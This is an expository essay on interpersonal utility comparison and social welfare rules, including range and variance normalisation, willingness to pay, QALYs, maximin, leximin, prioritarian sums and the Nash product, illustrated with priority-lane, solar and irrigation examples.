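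The range of a person's utilities depends only on their best and worst outcomes. We could take the others into account by dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, so that everyone's utilities have the same variance. Suppose there are four options, p, q, r and s. Ana gets 1 from p and nothing from the rest, while Ben gets 1 each from q and r and nothing from the other two. Their ranges are equal, but Ana's utilities vary less, so equalising the variance makes her gain of 1 count for more than either of his.

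| Options on the list | Standard deviations of Ana and Ben | One unit for Ana | One unit for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, r, s | 0.43 and 0.50 | 2.31 | 2.00 |
| Three versions of p, then q, r, s | 0.50 and 0.47 | 2.00 | 2.12 |

Option p beats q with the first list but loses to it with the second, even though the second list only splits p into three versions between which Ana and Ben are both indifferent. A planner who uses this method therefore has to decide how finely to divide the options, or how much weight to give each. Range normalisation doesn't have this problem, because copying an option doesn't change the best and worst outcomes. Normalising by variance also fails for the urgency numbers themselves. Type A's urgency never changes, so its standard deviation is zero and we can't divide by it.

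### Counting steps that people can notice

In the nineteenth century, the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed measuring happiness in a unit that doesn't depend on the list of options, the smallest increase a person can perceive. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng still uses this unit to defend comparisons between people. If getting into the lane raises Ana's happiness by five units and Ben's by two, Ana gains two and a half times as much.

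Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz worked out a version for social choice in 1952. As d'Aspremont describes it, they assume that each person can distinguish a limited number of levels among the alternatives, and they measure the strength of a preference by the number of levels between two alternatives. With further conditions, some much like those in the subtraction argument, they derive a rule that adds up these numbers.

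R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa replied with an example about two voters and two candidates. To measure how strongly the voters feel, we also ask them to rank 98 people who aren't standing. One voter is discerning and puts all 98 between her favourite and the other candidate, which makes 99 steps. The other voter cares about a single issue and divides everyone into those for it and those against it, so only one step separates the two candidates. Counting steps gives the discerning voter her way by 99 to 1, even though the other voter may feel far more strongly.

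The example is more damaging to Goodman and Markowitz than to Edgeworth. They count the distinctions a voter draws between candidates, whereas Edgeworth would count the degrees of happiness between seeing one candidate win and seeing the other win, and the single-issue voter might have hundreds of those. But this defence makes the counting harder, because it is easier to ask someone to rank candidates than to make her gradually happier until she notices.

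Even if we could count everyone's steps perfectly, we would still need a reason to treat one person's step as equal to another's. Ng argued in 1975 that people's thresholds for various feelings almost coincide, so the number of steps shouldn't differ much between them. D'Aspremont answers that this isn't a fundamental reason to use the method. Similar thresholds show that people discriminate about equally finely, but someone who doubts that the same facial expression indicates the same amount of feeling in everyone can also doubt that the smallest noticeable feeling is equally strong in everyone.

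### Money

The economist A. C. Pigou wrote in 1920 of the "measuring rod of money", and a toll uses money as its unit. An operator can ask each driver the most they would pay for a place in the lane, and let in those who would pay most. But that amount depends on what a pound is worth to each driver.

Let g be the utility a driver would gain from the place, and λ the utility of one more pound to that driver, known as the marginal utility of money. Paying p pounds costs her about p × λ in utility as long as p is small compared with her income. The most she would pay is the amount at which this cost equals her gain:

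p × λ = g, so p = g / λ

Suppose an extra pound is worth a fifth as much to someone with five times the income. One driver earns £20,000 and has an urgent trip, and another earns £100,000 and has an ordinary trip.

| Income | Gain from the place | Marginal utility of a pound | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 3 | 0.5 | £6 |
| £100,000 | 1 | 0.1 | £10 |

The richer driver gets in, though he gains only a third as much as the poorer one. Maximising the total that people would pay is the same as maximising the sum of their gains, with each person's gain weighted by 1/λ. Here the richer driver's weight is five times the poorer one's.

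Robbins would object that this criticism relies on a comparison too. But the operator can treat willingness to pay as a measure of gain only if a pound is worth the same to the richer driver as to the poorer one, and we can't know that either if we can't know that it is worth less to the richer driver. Income also affects willingness to pay within one life. If a driver's income rises fivefold and her trips matter to her as much as ever, she will pay more for the same place.

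Multiplying each person's willingness to pay by their marginal utility of money would correct this and take us back to g, but the operator would need to know how marginal utility differs between people. She turned to money because she didn't know that.

One way to choose a common unit is to scale everyone's utility so that marginal utility is the same at a poverty line. Gonczarowski and Segev report that a 2021 paper by Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber gives axioms that justify this scaling. Each person's attitude to risk then determines how much an extra pound counts at other incomes. At five times the poverty line, it counts 0.2 times as much as at the line if the person's utility is the logarithm of income, and about 0.45 times as much if it is the square root. The unit no longer favours rich people merely for being rich. It may still be unfair to someone on the poverty line who uses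 a wheelchair and has to spend much of any extra money on getting about, because the scaling assumes that an extra pound does as much for her as for anyone else at that income.

### Years of healthy life

Health services often compare treatments by quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, and death counts as zero. To find the value of a year with some illness, researchers might ask how many healthy years would be as good as ten years with the illness. If the answer is six, each year with the illness counts as 0.6. A treatment that raises one patient's quality of life from 0.5 to 0.75 for eight years produces 2 QALYs, as much as a treatment that gives another patient two more healthy years.

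This is like range normalisation with the ends fixed in advance. Since everyone's scale runs from death to full health, adding a treatment doesn't change the scores of the others, so the rule satisfies independence. The planner also knows she is assuming that a healthy year is worth the same to everybody. She may have decided, like List's planner with her fixed levels of deprivation and plenty, that nobody's healthy year should count for more than anyone else's, even if some people enjoy theirs more.

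But the assumption has an uncomfortable consequence for people with an incurable illness or disability. Suppose two patients will die without treatment and can live for ten more years with it. One would be in full health, and the other would have a condition that counts as 0.6. Saving the first produces 10 QALYs and saving the second only 6, so a service that maximises the total saves the first. The second patient may want to live just as much, and the lower-rated life is the only one they can have. A planner could count every year of life as 1 when lives are at stake, but she would then have two units and would need a rule for trading one against the other. Life years also don't help the highway operator value a football match or a job interview.

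### Measured stand-ins for utility

Engineers usually start from something they can measure, such as energy, minutes or data. Hall and colleagues point out that owners can't misreport a measured quantity, and that regulators often require criteria that anyone can verify. They also ask when a ranking based on such a proxy matches one based on people's true costs.

In their solar example, the cost to an owner of having output cut is

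cost = θ × (output available − output allowed)

where θ is how much one lost unit of energy matters to that owner. If the owners have identical roof panels and face the same tariff, θ may be the same for all of them, and minimising the total energy lost also minimises the total cost. If it differs, the stand-in can mislead. Suppose one owner loses 10p for each kilowatt-hour cut and another loses 30p, and the operator can cut either 6 kilowatt-hours from the first or 4 from the second. Going by energy, she cuts the second owner's output because 4 is less than 6. The cost is 120p, when cutting the first owner's output would have cost only 60p.

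Under unit comparability, Hall and colleagues' test is that every owner's measured cost must have the form

measured cost = a × true cost + bᵢ

The multiplier a must be positive and the same for every owner, but the constant bᵢ may differ between owners. One owner might have a much larger loan to repay than another, but this wouldn't matter as long as the operator's decision didn't affect the repayments. A stand-in of this form always gives the right ranking, because unit comparability allows exactly these changes. If the possible combinations of costs are varied enough, no other stand-in gives the right ranking under every weighted sum.

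Real solar panels will probably fail the test. An owner's output first replaces electricity the household would otherwise buy at a high price. Further output goes to uses the owner values less and less, and the rest is exported to the grid. Losing a kilowatt-hour of exports therefore harms the owner less than losing one that would have run the fridge. Even for a single owner, the harm isn't proportional to the energy lost once the cuts go beyond exports.

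The operator can get by with less if she gives up comparing gains and multiplies them instead. With savings measured from a benchmark, the test for the Nash product is

measured saving = λᵢ × (true saving)^α

where λᵢ is a positive number that may differ between owners and α is a positive number common to them all. When we multiply the measured savings together, the λᵢ combine into a single constant, which doesn't affect the ranking, and neither does raising everything to the same power. Hall and colleagues take as the benchmark the point where an owner exports nothing. If each exported kilowatt-hour is worth 5p to one owner and 20p to another, the product of their exports ranks allocations exactly as the product of their true savings does. The operator needs only a meter on each connection, provided she doesn't cut anyone below the benchmark.

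On the highway, the natural stand-in would be minutes saved. Suppose the priority lane saves everyone ten minutes a trip. A type B user who gets in on a quarter of days then saves 2.5 minutes a day on average, but their long-run gain is 0.75 if those days are all rushed and 0.25 if they are all quiet. Because the same average saving can go with different gains, no multiplier, constant or power can convert minutes saved into the true gain, even for type B users alone.

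## Comparing levels: maximin, leximin and mixed rules

An operator who can't measure how much each user gains from the priority lane may still be able to tell which users are worse off. Roberts suggests that these comparisons are also easier to understand. Most of us know what it means for Ana to be better off than Ben, but it is less clear what "three times as well off" would mean. An operator who can compare only levels can't add up utilities, and under the rules that remain, the user at one position in the ranking from worst-off to best-off determines the choice.

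### Why one position decides

The operator can apply such a rule without numbers, by ranking everybody's situations at x and y on one list. Suppose the list, from worst to best, is Ana at x, Ben at y, Ana at y, Cara at y, Ben at x, Cara at x. The worst-off person at x is below the worst-off person at y, so maximin and leximin both favour y, even though Ben and Cara are better off at x.

The two-person case shows why there are so few rules to choose from. Anonymity lets us list the lower utility first, so we can compare (1, 4) with (2, 3).

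1. Level comparability lets us replace 1, 2, 3 and 4 with any four numbers in the same order, such as 0, 1, 2 and 100, or 0, 98, 99 and 100. The ranking must stay the same, so one verdict covers every case in which one pair lies strictly inside the other.
2. The two pairs can't tie. If they did, (1, 4) would also tie with (1.5, 2.5), which lies inside it too. But (2, 3) is better for both people than (1.5, 2.5).
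3. So either the inner pair always wins, and the lower utility decides, or the outer pair always wins, and the higher utility decides.

With three people, the middle position could decide instead. The operator can't let two positions outvote the third, though, because that can produce a cycle:

| Outcome | Lowest utility | Middle utility | Highest utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| y | 2 | 6 | 7 |
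| z | 1 | 5 | 9 |

Here x beats y at the lowest and highest positions, y beats z at the lowest and middle positions, and z beats x at the middle and highest positions. The same pattern makes majority voting fail, and d'Aspremont describes the general result as an analogue of Arrow's theorem in which the dictator is a position instead of a person. If we also require continuity, the rule must rank all outcomes by the utility at that position alone.

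### Hammond equity and the worst-off

To choose among the positions, we need a condition about fairness. The economist Peter Hammond proposed one in 1976. Suppose two outcomes, u and v, differ only for persons i and j, and

vᵢ < uᵢ < uⱼ < vⱼ

Suppose person i is worse off than person j in both outcomes u and v, but i prefers u to v and j prefers v to u. Hammond equity requires society to rank u at least as high as v.

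Hammond equity excludes the median. In a move from (1, 5, 9) to (2, 4, 9), the worst-off person gains and the middle person loses, so Hammond equity requires the rule to rank the new distribution at least as high as the old one. A rule that followed the middle position would rank it lower, because the middle utility falls from 5 to 4. The move from (1, 5, 9) to (2, 5, 8) excludes the highest position in the same way. Only the lowest position remains, so the rule must be maximin.

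Hammond equity is much stronger than the Pigou–Dalton principle, the usual condition on transfers, which covers only cases where the worse-off person gains exactly as much as the better-off person loses. Hammond equity applies however much the better-off person loses and however little the worse-off person gains (Sakamoto 2020, *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being*). An operator who can compare only levels can't use the Pigou–Dalton principle, because she can't tell whether a gain and a loss are equal.

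She also can't favour equality only slightly. Suppose that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on it, and that she favours the worse-off person in just one conflict between two people. Every other such conflict has the same order of levels, so she must favour the worse-off person in all of them.

### From maximin to leximin

Maximin violates the strong Pareto principle, since it treats (1, 2) and (1, 3) as equally good. It can also fail to guide a decision. In an example from Moulin, a city must choose a site for a toxic waste dump, and everyone wants to live as far from it as possible. If every possible site has someone living next to it, the lowest utility is the same whichever site the city chooses, so maximin ranks the sites equally. Leximin selects the site with the fewest people living next to it.

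Leximin is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, the strong Pareto principle and Hammond equity. To see how the proof works for two people, compare (3, 4) with (1, 9), using (1.5, 2) as a stepping stone:

1. By Hammond equity, (1.5, 2) is at least as good as (1, 9).
2. By the strong Pareto principle, (3, 4) is better than (1.5, 2).
3. So (3, 4) is better than (1, 9).

If the lowest utilities are equal, as in (1, 3) and (1, 2), the strong Pareto principle settles the matter by itself. With three people, we can get from (1, 8, 9) to (2, 3, 4) by changing at most two people's utilities at a time:

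| Ana | Ben | Cara | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | |
| 1.5 | 8 | 4 | At least as good, by Hammond equity for Ana and Cara |
| 1.8 | 3 | 4 | At least as good, by Hammond equity for Ana and Ben |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | Better, by the strong Pareto principle |

The same method works for a thousand better-off people if we split Ana's gain into a thousand smaller gains. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, proved more generally that when social choice rests on comparisons of levels, with an unrestricted domain and independence of irrelevant alternatives, equity in choices that affect two people extends to all choices. Someone who accepts Hammond equity because only one person loses each time must therefore also accept it when everyone but Ana loses.

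A drawback of leximin is that it is not continuous. In Sakamoto's example, (1, 3) is better than (1, 2), but (1 + ε, 2) is better than (1, 3) for any ε between 0 and 1. Raising the first person's utility in (1, 2) from 1 to 1.001 therefore reverses the ranking. No rule can satisfy Hammond equity, the strong Pareto principle and continuity together.

Hall and colleagues think this matters when an automated system relies on noisy measurements. Suppose a grid operator's readings for one owner fluctuate between 1 and 1.001, and the choice is between (1, 300) and (1.001, 2). The system might keep switching between the two. With a continuous welfare function, noise causes switching only between options that the function rates as almost equally good. Maximin is continuous, but this would do little to protect the second owner, because maximin ignores the difference between 300 and 2 and so rates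 the two options as almost equal.

### Rawls's difference principle

Economists often call maximin "Rawlsian", after John Rawls's difference principle, which says that inequalities should be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. But Rawls applied the principle to shares of primary goods, not to utilities, and only to the major institutions of society. He also ranked it third, after the requirements that basic liberties be equal and as extensive as possible and that positions be fairly open to everyone. The difference principle governs what is left, such as income, wealth and the powers that go with positions of responsibility. A higher income for the worst-off can't justify giving them fewer liberties than other people.

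As d'Aspremont explains, Rawls uses the same index of primary goods for everyone, so a sceptic's suggestion that Ana feels everything ten times as strongly as Ben doesn't affect how much either receives.

But someone has to construct the index. Suppose Ana earns £20,000 and scores 6 for authority at work, while Ben earns £30,000 and scores 2. Ana is worse off if a point of authority is worth less than £2,500, and Ben is worse off if it is worth more. Moulin objects that a single index imposes the same trade-offs on everybody, although people reasonably differ over how much danger they would accept for higher pay.

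Rawls answers that free and equal people with different aims would have to agree on the index of primary goods as part of an agreement about justice. The index isn't supposed to describe what each of them wants. This replaces Robbins's problem of comparing minds with the problem of justifying the weights in the index, though the weights don't affect who is worse off when one person has less of every good.

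### Any loss for the smallest gain

Suppose three people have utilities of 1, 90 and 90, and a change would give them 1.1, 2 and 2. Maximin and leximin both favour the change, although the first person gains only 0.1 and the others lose 88 each. Many critics consider this reason enough to reject both rules.

The rules give this result because they use only comparisons of levels. An increasing function can leave 1 unchanged and turn 1.1, 2 and 90 into 50, 51 and 52. On the new scale, the change takes people from (1, 52, 52) to (50, 51, 51), so the first person gains 49 and the others lose 1 each. Most of us would approve of that. An operator who can compare only levels must treat the two descriptions as equivalent, so if she approves of the change on one scale, she must approve of it on the other.

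A defender can reply that level comparisons may be the only ones we can trust. The objection depends on comparing the size of the first person's gain with that of the others' losses, so an operator who can't make this comparison has no grounds for accepting it. But she also can't rule out that she is imposing large losses for a small gain, and it isn't obvious why she should always side with the worst-off when she can't compare gains and losses.

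If she thinks the sizes are meaningful but unknown, she can estimate them. Roberts describes a method like the Borda rule, in which the lowest level that anyone reaches in any outcome scores 0, the next lowest scores 1, and so on. If the two outcomes above are the only ones, the levels 1, 1.1, 2 and 90 score 0, 1, 2 and 3. The total falls from 6 to 5, so she rejects the change. But this method also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. If other outcomes on the list contained three more levels between 1 and 1.1, the total would rise from 12 to 14 and she would approve the change.

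Someone who knows exactly how much everybody gains and loses can also adopt leximin and give the worst-off absolute priority. Tungodden's *Hammond Equity* derives leximin from a very weak condition on choices between two people, and concludes that a restriction resembling level comparability isn't essential to the derivation. But a person with full information can't appeal to ignorance to justify accepting losses of 88 for a gain of 0.1, and has to defend that trade on its merits.

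How objectionable this priority seems depends partly on what the operator is sharing out. Moulin imagines choosing a site for a public facility in a city built along a straight line. If 99 people live at one end and one person lives at the other, maximin puts the facility in the middle, so 99 people travel half the length of the city to save one person from travelling all of it. The utilitarian sum puts it next to the 99. Moulin finds the sum more appealing for a swimming pool, but equal access more appealing for a police station, because a police station meets a basic need.

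The same city also shows that it can be hard to identify the worst-off. Let it be 10 km long, with Ana at 4 km, Ben at 7 km and Cara at 10 km. We might measure how well off they are by how short their journeys are, or by how much shorter they are than they would be if the facility were at the worst site for that person:

| Site | Journeys of Ana, Ben and Cara | Kilometres saved compared with each person's worst site |
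|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 1, 2 and 5 | 5, 5 and 5 |
| 7 km | 3, 0 and 3 | 3, 7 and 7 |

Maximin chooses 7 km on the first measure and 5 km on the second. Both measures use kilometres, and everybody's journey is easy to check, but the measures have different zero points. The utilitarian sum chooses 7 km on both, because changing a person's zero point doesn't affect comparisons of gains. So level comparisons may be easier to understand than comparisons of gains without being more reliable.

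### Rules between the sum and maximin

An operator who can compare both levels and gains can give the worst-off some priority without making it absolute. According to a theorem of Roberts's from 1980, which Hall and colleagues restate for costs, the continuous rules available under full comparability have the form

W = ū + g(u₁ − ū, …, uₙ − ū)

where ū is average utility and g depends only on how far each person is from the average. Adding the same amount to everyone's utility doesn't change these deviations. If we double all the deviations, g must double too, so changing the common unit doesn't affect the ranking.

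One choice of g is the lowest deviation multiplied by some α between 0 and 1. This gives

W = (1 − α) × average utility + α × lowest utility

which is the utilitarian sum (divided by the number of people) when α = 0 and maximin when α = 1. If the gains in the first section's example with three options are utilities on a common scale, we get:

| Option | Utilities | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
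| P | 1 and 10 | 5.50 | 4.15 | 1 |
| Q | 4 and 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4 |
| R | 3 and 7 | 5.00 | 4.40 | 3 |

P is best if α is below 0.2, R is best if α is between 0.2 and 0.5, and Q is best if α is above 0.5.

This mixture singles out the worst-off and treats everyone else alike. The Gini version takes every gap into account:

W = ū − (1/2n²) × (the sum of |uᵢ − uⱼ| over all i and j)

With three people, this gives the lowest utility a weight of 5/9, the middle one 3/9 and the highest 1/9. Since all the weights are positive, the rule satisfies the strong Pareto principle, unlike a rule that minimises the Gini index alone.

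But under the Gini version, people whom a choice doesn't affect can determine its outcome. Suppose a change would raise Ana's utility from 2 to 3 and lower Ben's from 8 to 6, while Cara's stays the same.

| Cara's utility | Welfare before | Welfare after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44/9 | 43/9 | Reject the change |
| 0 | 14/9 | 15/9 | Make the change |

If Cara is better off than Ben, he is in the middle, and his loss counts for more than it would if he were the best-off. Moulin sees a practical problem with rules like this, because the operator has to decide exactly which unaffected people to include before choosing between two options. An egalitarian can answer that inequality is a relation among everyone in a society, so Cara's position matters even if nothing happens to her.

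Whether we accept that answer strongly affects the choice of rule. Suppose there are at least three people, and we assume full comparability, anonymity, the strong Pareto principle, minimal equity, and that unaffected people have no influence. Blackorby and Bossert report that only leximin and rules that follow the utilitarian sum whenever the totals differ meet these conditions. Sakamoto regards the condition about unaffected people as the least legitimate, and replaces it with a weaker one, under which a position in the ranking has no influence if its utility is the same in both outcomes. This allows the Gini version, other rules with weights that depend on rank, and combinations of these with leximin.

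### Prioritarian sums

Prioritarians hold that a gain matters more the worse off the person who receives it, regardless of how other people are doing. They add up a function of utility instead of utility itself:

W = f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(uₙ)

The function f is increasing and concave, so each extra unit of utility adds less to welfare than the one before. If f is the square root, the change from (1, 90, 90) to (1.1, 2, 2) reduces welfare from about 20.0 to 3.9, so a prioritarian would reject it. People whose utility is unchanged also don't affect the comparison, because their terms are the same in both sums.

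However, full comparability doesn't provide enough information to use the square root, because adding the same number to everyone's utility can change the ranking. The pairs (1, 9) and (4, 4) tie, since √1 + √9 and √4 + √4 are both 4. If we add 5 to everyone's utility, (6, 14) scores 6.19 and (9, 9) scores 6. A prioritarian who uses square roots therefore needs a meaningful zero that marks the same level of well-being for everyone, such as a poverty line. Never getting into the priority lane would give each user a zero, but two people who never get in may not be equally well off.

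An exponential function doesn't need a meaningful zero, but it does need a meaningful unit. Let W be minus the sum of 2⁻ᵘ over all people, where u is a person's utility. Adding a constant to everyone's utility multiplies every term by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. Halving everyone's utility can reverse the ranking. For example, (2, 2) ranks above (1, 4), with W equal to −0.50 and −0.56 respectively, but after halving, (1, 1) ranks below (0.5, 2), with W equal to −1 and −0.96. Blackorby and Bossert give theorems that single out power functions when there is a common zero and exponential functions when there is a common unit of fixed size.

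Even then, the operator has to decide how quickly f levels off. Moulin describes one family of functions for positive utilities that starts with utility itself, which gives the utilitarian sum. As the priority for the worst-off increases, the family passes through the logarithm, which gives the Nash product, and approaches leximin.

### Why more information leaves more rules

Each additional kind of comparison reduces the changes of scale that must leave a rule's ranking unchanged, so the rules already available remain available and others are added. For example, adding a common zero to full comparability makes the square-root rule available. If utilities had a fixed common zero and a fixed common unit, no changes of scale would remain, and comparability would exclude no rule.

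A planner who can compare only gains has a reason to add them up, and one who can compare only levels has a reason to use leximin. d'Aspremont finds it disturbing that assumptions about what we can compare may entirely explain the difference between the two rules, since we might have expected it to rest on a disagreement about justice. If a planner can compare both gains and levels, neither reason applies, and she needs an ethical argument, for instance about whether unaffected people should count or how much a gain to the worst-off is worth. In the example with P, Q and R, better measurement might confirm that R gives people 3 and 7 on a common scale, but she would still have to decide whether α should be 0.1 or 0.4.

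## The Nash product: multiplying gains over a benchmark

An operator can avoid Sen's dictatorship result, even if she can't compare gains or levels between people, by measuring each person's gains from a fixed benchmark, such as nobody being served. If Ana's utility is 2 at the benchmark, 4 at y and 5 at x, her gain at x is 1.5 times her gain at y, whatever zero and unit we choose for her utility.

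### The division argument

Suppose one outcome gives Ana and Ben gains of (2, 6) over the benchmark and another gives them (4, 3).

1. Cardinal non-comparability lets us choose each person's unit separately. Dividing Ana's gains by 2 and Ben's by 3 turns (2, 6) into (1, 2) and (4, 3) into (2, 1).
2. By anonymity, (1, 2) and (2, 1) are equally good.
3. So (2, 6) and (4, 3) are equally good too. Both have a product of 12.

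When the products differ, by the weak Pareto principle, the pair with the larger product ranks higher. For example, (3, 5) has a product of 15 and is better for both people than (2.5, 4.8), which has a product of 12 and therefore ties with (4, 3). So (3, 5) also ranks above (4, 3).

This is the subtraction argument for the utilitarian sum, with division in place of subtraction. Multiplying Ana's gains by 3 adds log 3 to their logarithms, just as unit comparability allowed us to add a constant to one person's utilities. The earlier proof therefore works here for any number of people if we replace utilities with the logarithms of gains.

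The argument works only if everybody gains something. If one person gains nothing, the product is zero however much the others gain. If two people fall below the benchmark, their losses multiply to a positive number, so (−2, −3) would tie with (2, 3).

### Full and partial independence

To let the benchmark count, we have to weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives. Shilov and colleagues call the weaker condition partial independence. The planner fixes one benchmark in advance, and the ranking of any set of outcomes may depend only on people's utilities at those outcomes and at the benchmark. With this condition in place of full independence, the rules available under cardinal non-comparability have the form

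W = (u₁ − b₁)^c₁ × … × (uₙ − bₙ)^cₙ

Hall and colleagues allow some exponents to be zero, provided at least one is positive, so they still permit a dictatorship. Anonymity rules it out by making all the exponents equal.

Elokda and colleagues state the result more loosely. They write that the product is the only function that satisfies the Pareto principle and independence under cardinal non-comparability, and that it needs a benchmark. But no acceptable rule satisfies full independence under cardinal non-comparability, and the product itself violates it. Two of the earlier allocations of the priority lane give type A and type B users long-run gains of (0.5, 0.75) and (0.6, 0.6) over never getting in. Suppose an old permit scheme already lets type A users in on a fifth of days, which is worth 0.4 to them, and the operator uses this scheme as her benchmark.

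| Benchmark | Product for (0.5, 0.75) | Product for (0.6, 0.6) | Better allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | (0.5, 0.75) |
| (0.4, 0) | 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | (0.6, 0.6) |

The ranking reverses even though nobody's utility at either allocation has changed. This violates full independence, whether the operatorchose a different benchmark or people's utilities at the same benchmark changed.

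The looser statement is correct when utilities are positive and measured on a ratio scale. Baccelli points out that the product then satisfies even full independence. But the planner must already know each person's zero point.

### From bargaining to social welfare

The product comes from the theory of bargaining. The mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), looked for the agreement that two people should reach when either of them can refuse. In the summary by Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, the problem consists of all the pairs of lottery utilities that the two could reach by agreement, together with the pair they get at the status quo. Nash imposed four conditions:

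1. No other feasible agreement is better for both people.
2. If their positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
3. Changing either person's zero or unit doesn't change the agreement.
4. If some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one doesn't, it is still chosen.

Economists also call Nash's fourth condition independence of irrelevant alternatives. It concerns what people choose when some options are removed, unlike the condition of the same name in Arrow's theorem, which limits the utilities that may affect the ranking of two options.

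An example from Moulin shows how the four conditions lead to the product. Two companies share a shop and can divide the year between three ways of setting it up, but they can't pay each other. If the benchmark is each company's lowest possible sales, their gains from a full year of each set-up are, in thousands of dollars:

| Set-up | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| a | 30 | 0 |
| b | 20 | 30 |
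| c | 0 | 70 |

The product is highest if they use b for seven eighths of the year and c for the rest, which gives gains of 17.5 and 35. The third condition lets us measure the first company's gains in units of 17.5 and the second's in units of 35, so that this agreement becomes (1, 1). In these units the totals for a, b and c are 1.71, 2 and 2, so no mixture has a total above 2. If the companies could divide a total of 2 in any way they liked, they would choose (1, 1) by the first two conditions. The fourth condition implies that they should still choose it when we remove the agreements that aren't available.

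Roth proved that we can replace the first condition with the requirement that both people do better than at the status quo. Efficiency then follows from the other conditions.

Nash's solution picks one agreement from a set of possible agreements. In 1979 Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura turned it into a social welfare function, which ranks all outcomes. They assumed the Pareto principle, anonymity, continuity and a form of independence that allows for a benchmark. Their benchmark, in a description quoted by Gonczarowski and Segev, is "one of the worst states for all individuals that we may imagine", such as everybody's death, rather than the result of failed talks.

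Death is so bad a benchmark that we can safely assume nobody falls below it, but using it also affects how the product treats everyday choices. Suppose that a place in the priority lane would raise Ana's utility over death from 1,000 to 1,002, an increase of 0.2 per cent, and Ben's from 1,000 to 1,001, an increase of 0.1 per cent. For changes this small, the product gives almost the same ranking as adding up the percentages. In effect, each person's distance from death becomes the unit for comparing their gains. If Ana valued the lane just as much but her life were worth 2,000 to her, her increase would be only 0.1 per cent, and she would lose her advantage over Ben because her life was worth more to her.

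### The family from the sum to maximin

The product lies between the utilitarian sum and leximin in the family of functions mentioned earlier, which Moulin derives from four assumptions about positive utilities. The function is continuous, people unaffected by a choice have no influence on it, multiplying everybody's utility by the same number changes nothing, and a transfer that narrows the gap between two people never lowers welfare. Applied to gains, the functions that remain are

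W = u₁^(1−α)/(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)/(1−α)

where α is zero or more, and each term becomes log uᵢ when α = 1. The utilitarian sum is the case α = 0 and the Nash product is the case α = 1. As α goes to infinity, the best allocation approaches one that maximin would choose.

Multiplying one person's gains by a positive number k multiplies their term by k^(1−α), which has the same effect as changing their weight. At α = 1, the term instead becomes log k + log uᵢ. Since log k is the same whatever the operator decides, it doesn't affect the ranking.

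To see the effect on an allocation, let two people share a day on a machine, with gains of p and q for each hour they use it. If x is the first person's share of the day, W is highest where moving a little time between them makes no difference:

p^(1−α) · x^(−α) = q^(1−α) · (1 − x)^(−α)

This rearranges to

x / (1 − x) = (p/q)^((1−α)/α)

When α = 1, the exponent is zero and each person gets half the day, whatever p and q are. The next table shows the first person's share when the recorded gains per hour are 2 and 1, and again after we divide all the first person's numbers by four.

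| α | Share with gains of 2 and 1 | Share with gains of 0.5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian sum) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1/2 (sum of square roots) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 (Nash product) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Infinity (maximin) | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A person with larger utility numbers gets more time if α is below 1 and less if it is above 1. Moulin notes that people can therefore benefit under the sum by exaggerating how much they enjoy something, and under maximin by playing it down, but neither helps under the product.

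### Sharing water for irrigation

Shilov and colleagues apply the Nash product to irrigation. Farms differ in their land and crops, so a regulator can't easily compare what a cubic metre of water is worth to different farmers. The farmers also own water rights of different sizes. Anonymity would mean ignoring these rights, so Shilov and colleagues drop it and use the rights as exponents in the product.

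Let farmer i have rights cᵢ, receive xᵢ of the water and gain qᵢ from each unit. If the benchmark is no water, the regulator maximises

W = (q₁x₁)^c₁ × … × (qₙxₙ)^cₙ

The logarithm of W is the sum of all the terms cᵢ log qᵢ and cᵢ log xᵢ, and the regulator can affect only the second kind. At the best allocation, moving a drop from one farmer to another makes no difference, so cᵢ/xᵢ must be the same for everybody. Each farmer's share of the water therefore equals their share of the rights:

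xᵢ = total water × cᵢ / (c₁ + … + cₙ)

With rights of 5, 3 and 2 and a supply of 1,000 cubic metres, the farmers get 500, 300 and 200. The split is the same even if the third farmer's crop is worth ten times as much per cubic metre as the others'. Many places already share water in proportion to rights, and the derivation gives regulators a reason to do so that doesn't depend on valuing anyone's harvest.

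The allocation depends on how quickly each farmer's gains level off as they get more water, though not on the unit in which we measure those gains. Suppose two farmers have equal rights, and the first gains in proportion to the water while the second's gain grows with its square root, because the first few cubic metres save the crop. The logarithm of a square root is half the logarithm of the number itself, so the effect is the same as halving the second farmer's rights. The second farmer gets a third of the water and the first gets two thirds.

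The choice of benchmark affects the shares here too. Suppose two farmers with equal rights share 100 units of water worth £1 each to both of them, and one has spent £20 on seed. Shilov and colleagues would measure each farmer's gain against having paid such costs and received no water, so each would get 50 units. If we measured gains against not farming, we would maximise (x − 20)(100 − x), where x is the share of the farmer who bought the seed, and that farmer would get 60. Shilov and colleagues prefer to leave upfront costs out because farmers may not disclose them, and because they want only the rights to affect the shares. Maximising the product doesn't test whether the existing rights are fair.

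### Does the product compare people?

According to Elokda and colleagues, the benchmark allows trade-offs between people without comparing their utilities, because each person's improvement is measured against that person's own benchmark. We can test this on the two priority lane allocations, with never getting in as the benchmark. Type B users gain 0.75 under the first allocation and 0.6 under the second, while type A users gain 0.5 under the first and 0.6 under the second. Type B's gain is therefore 1.25 times as large under the first, and type A's is 1.2 times as large under the second. Because 1.25 is larger than 1.2, the product is higher under the first allocation, which type B prefers.

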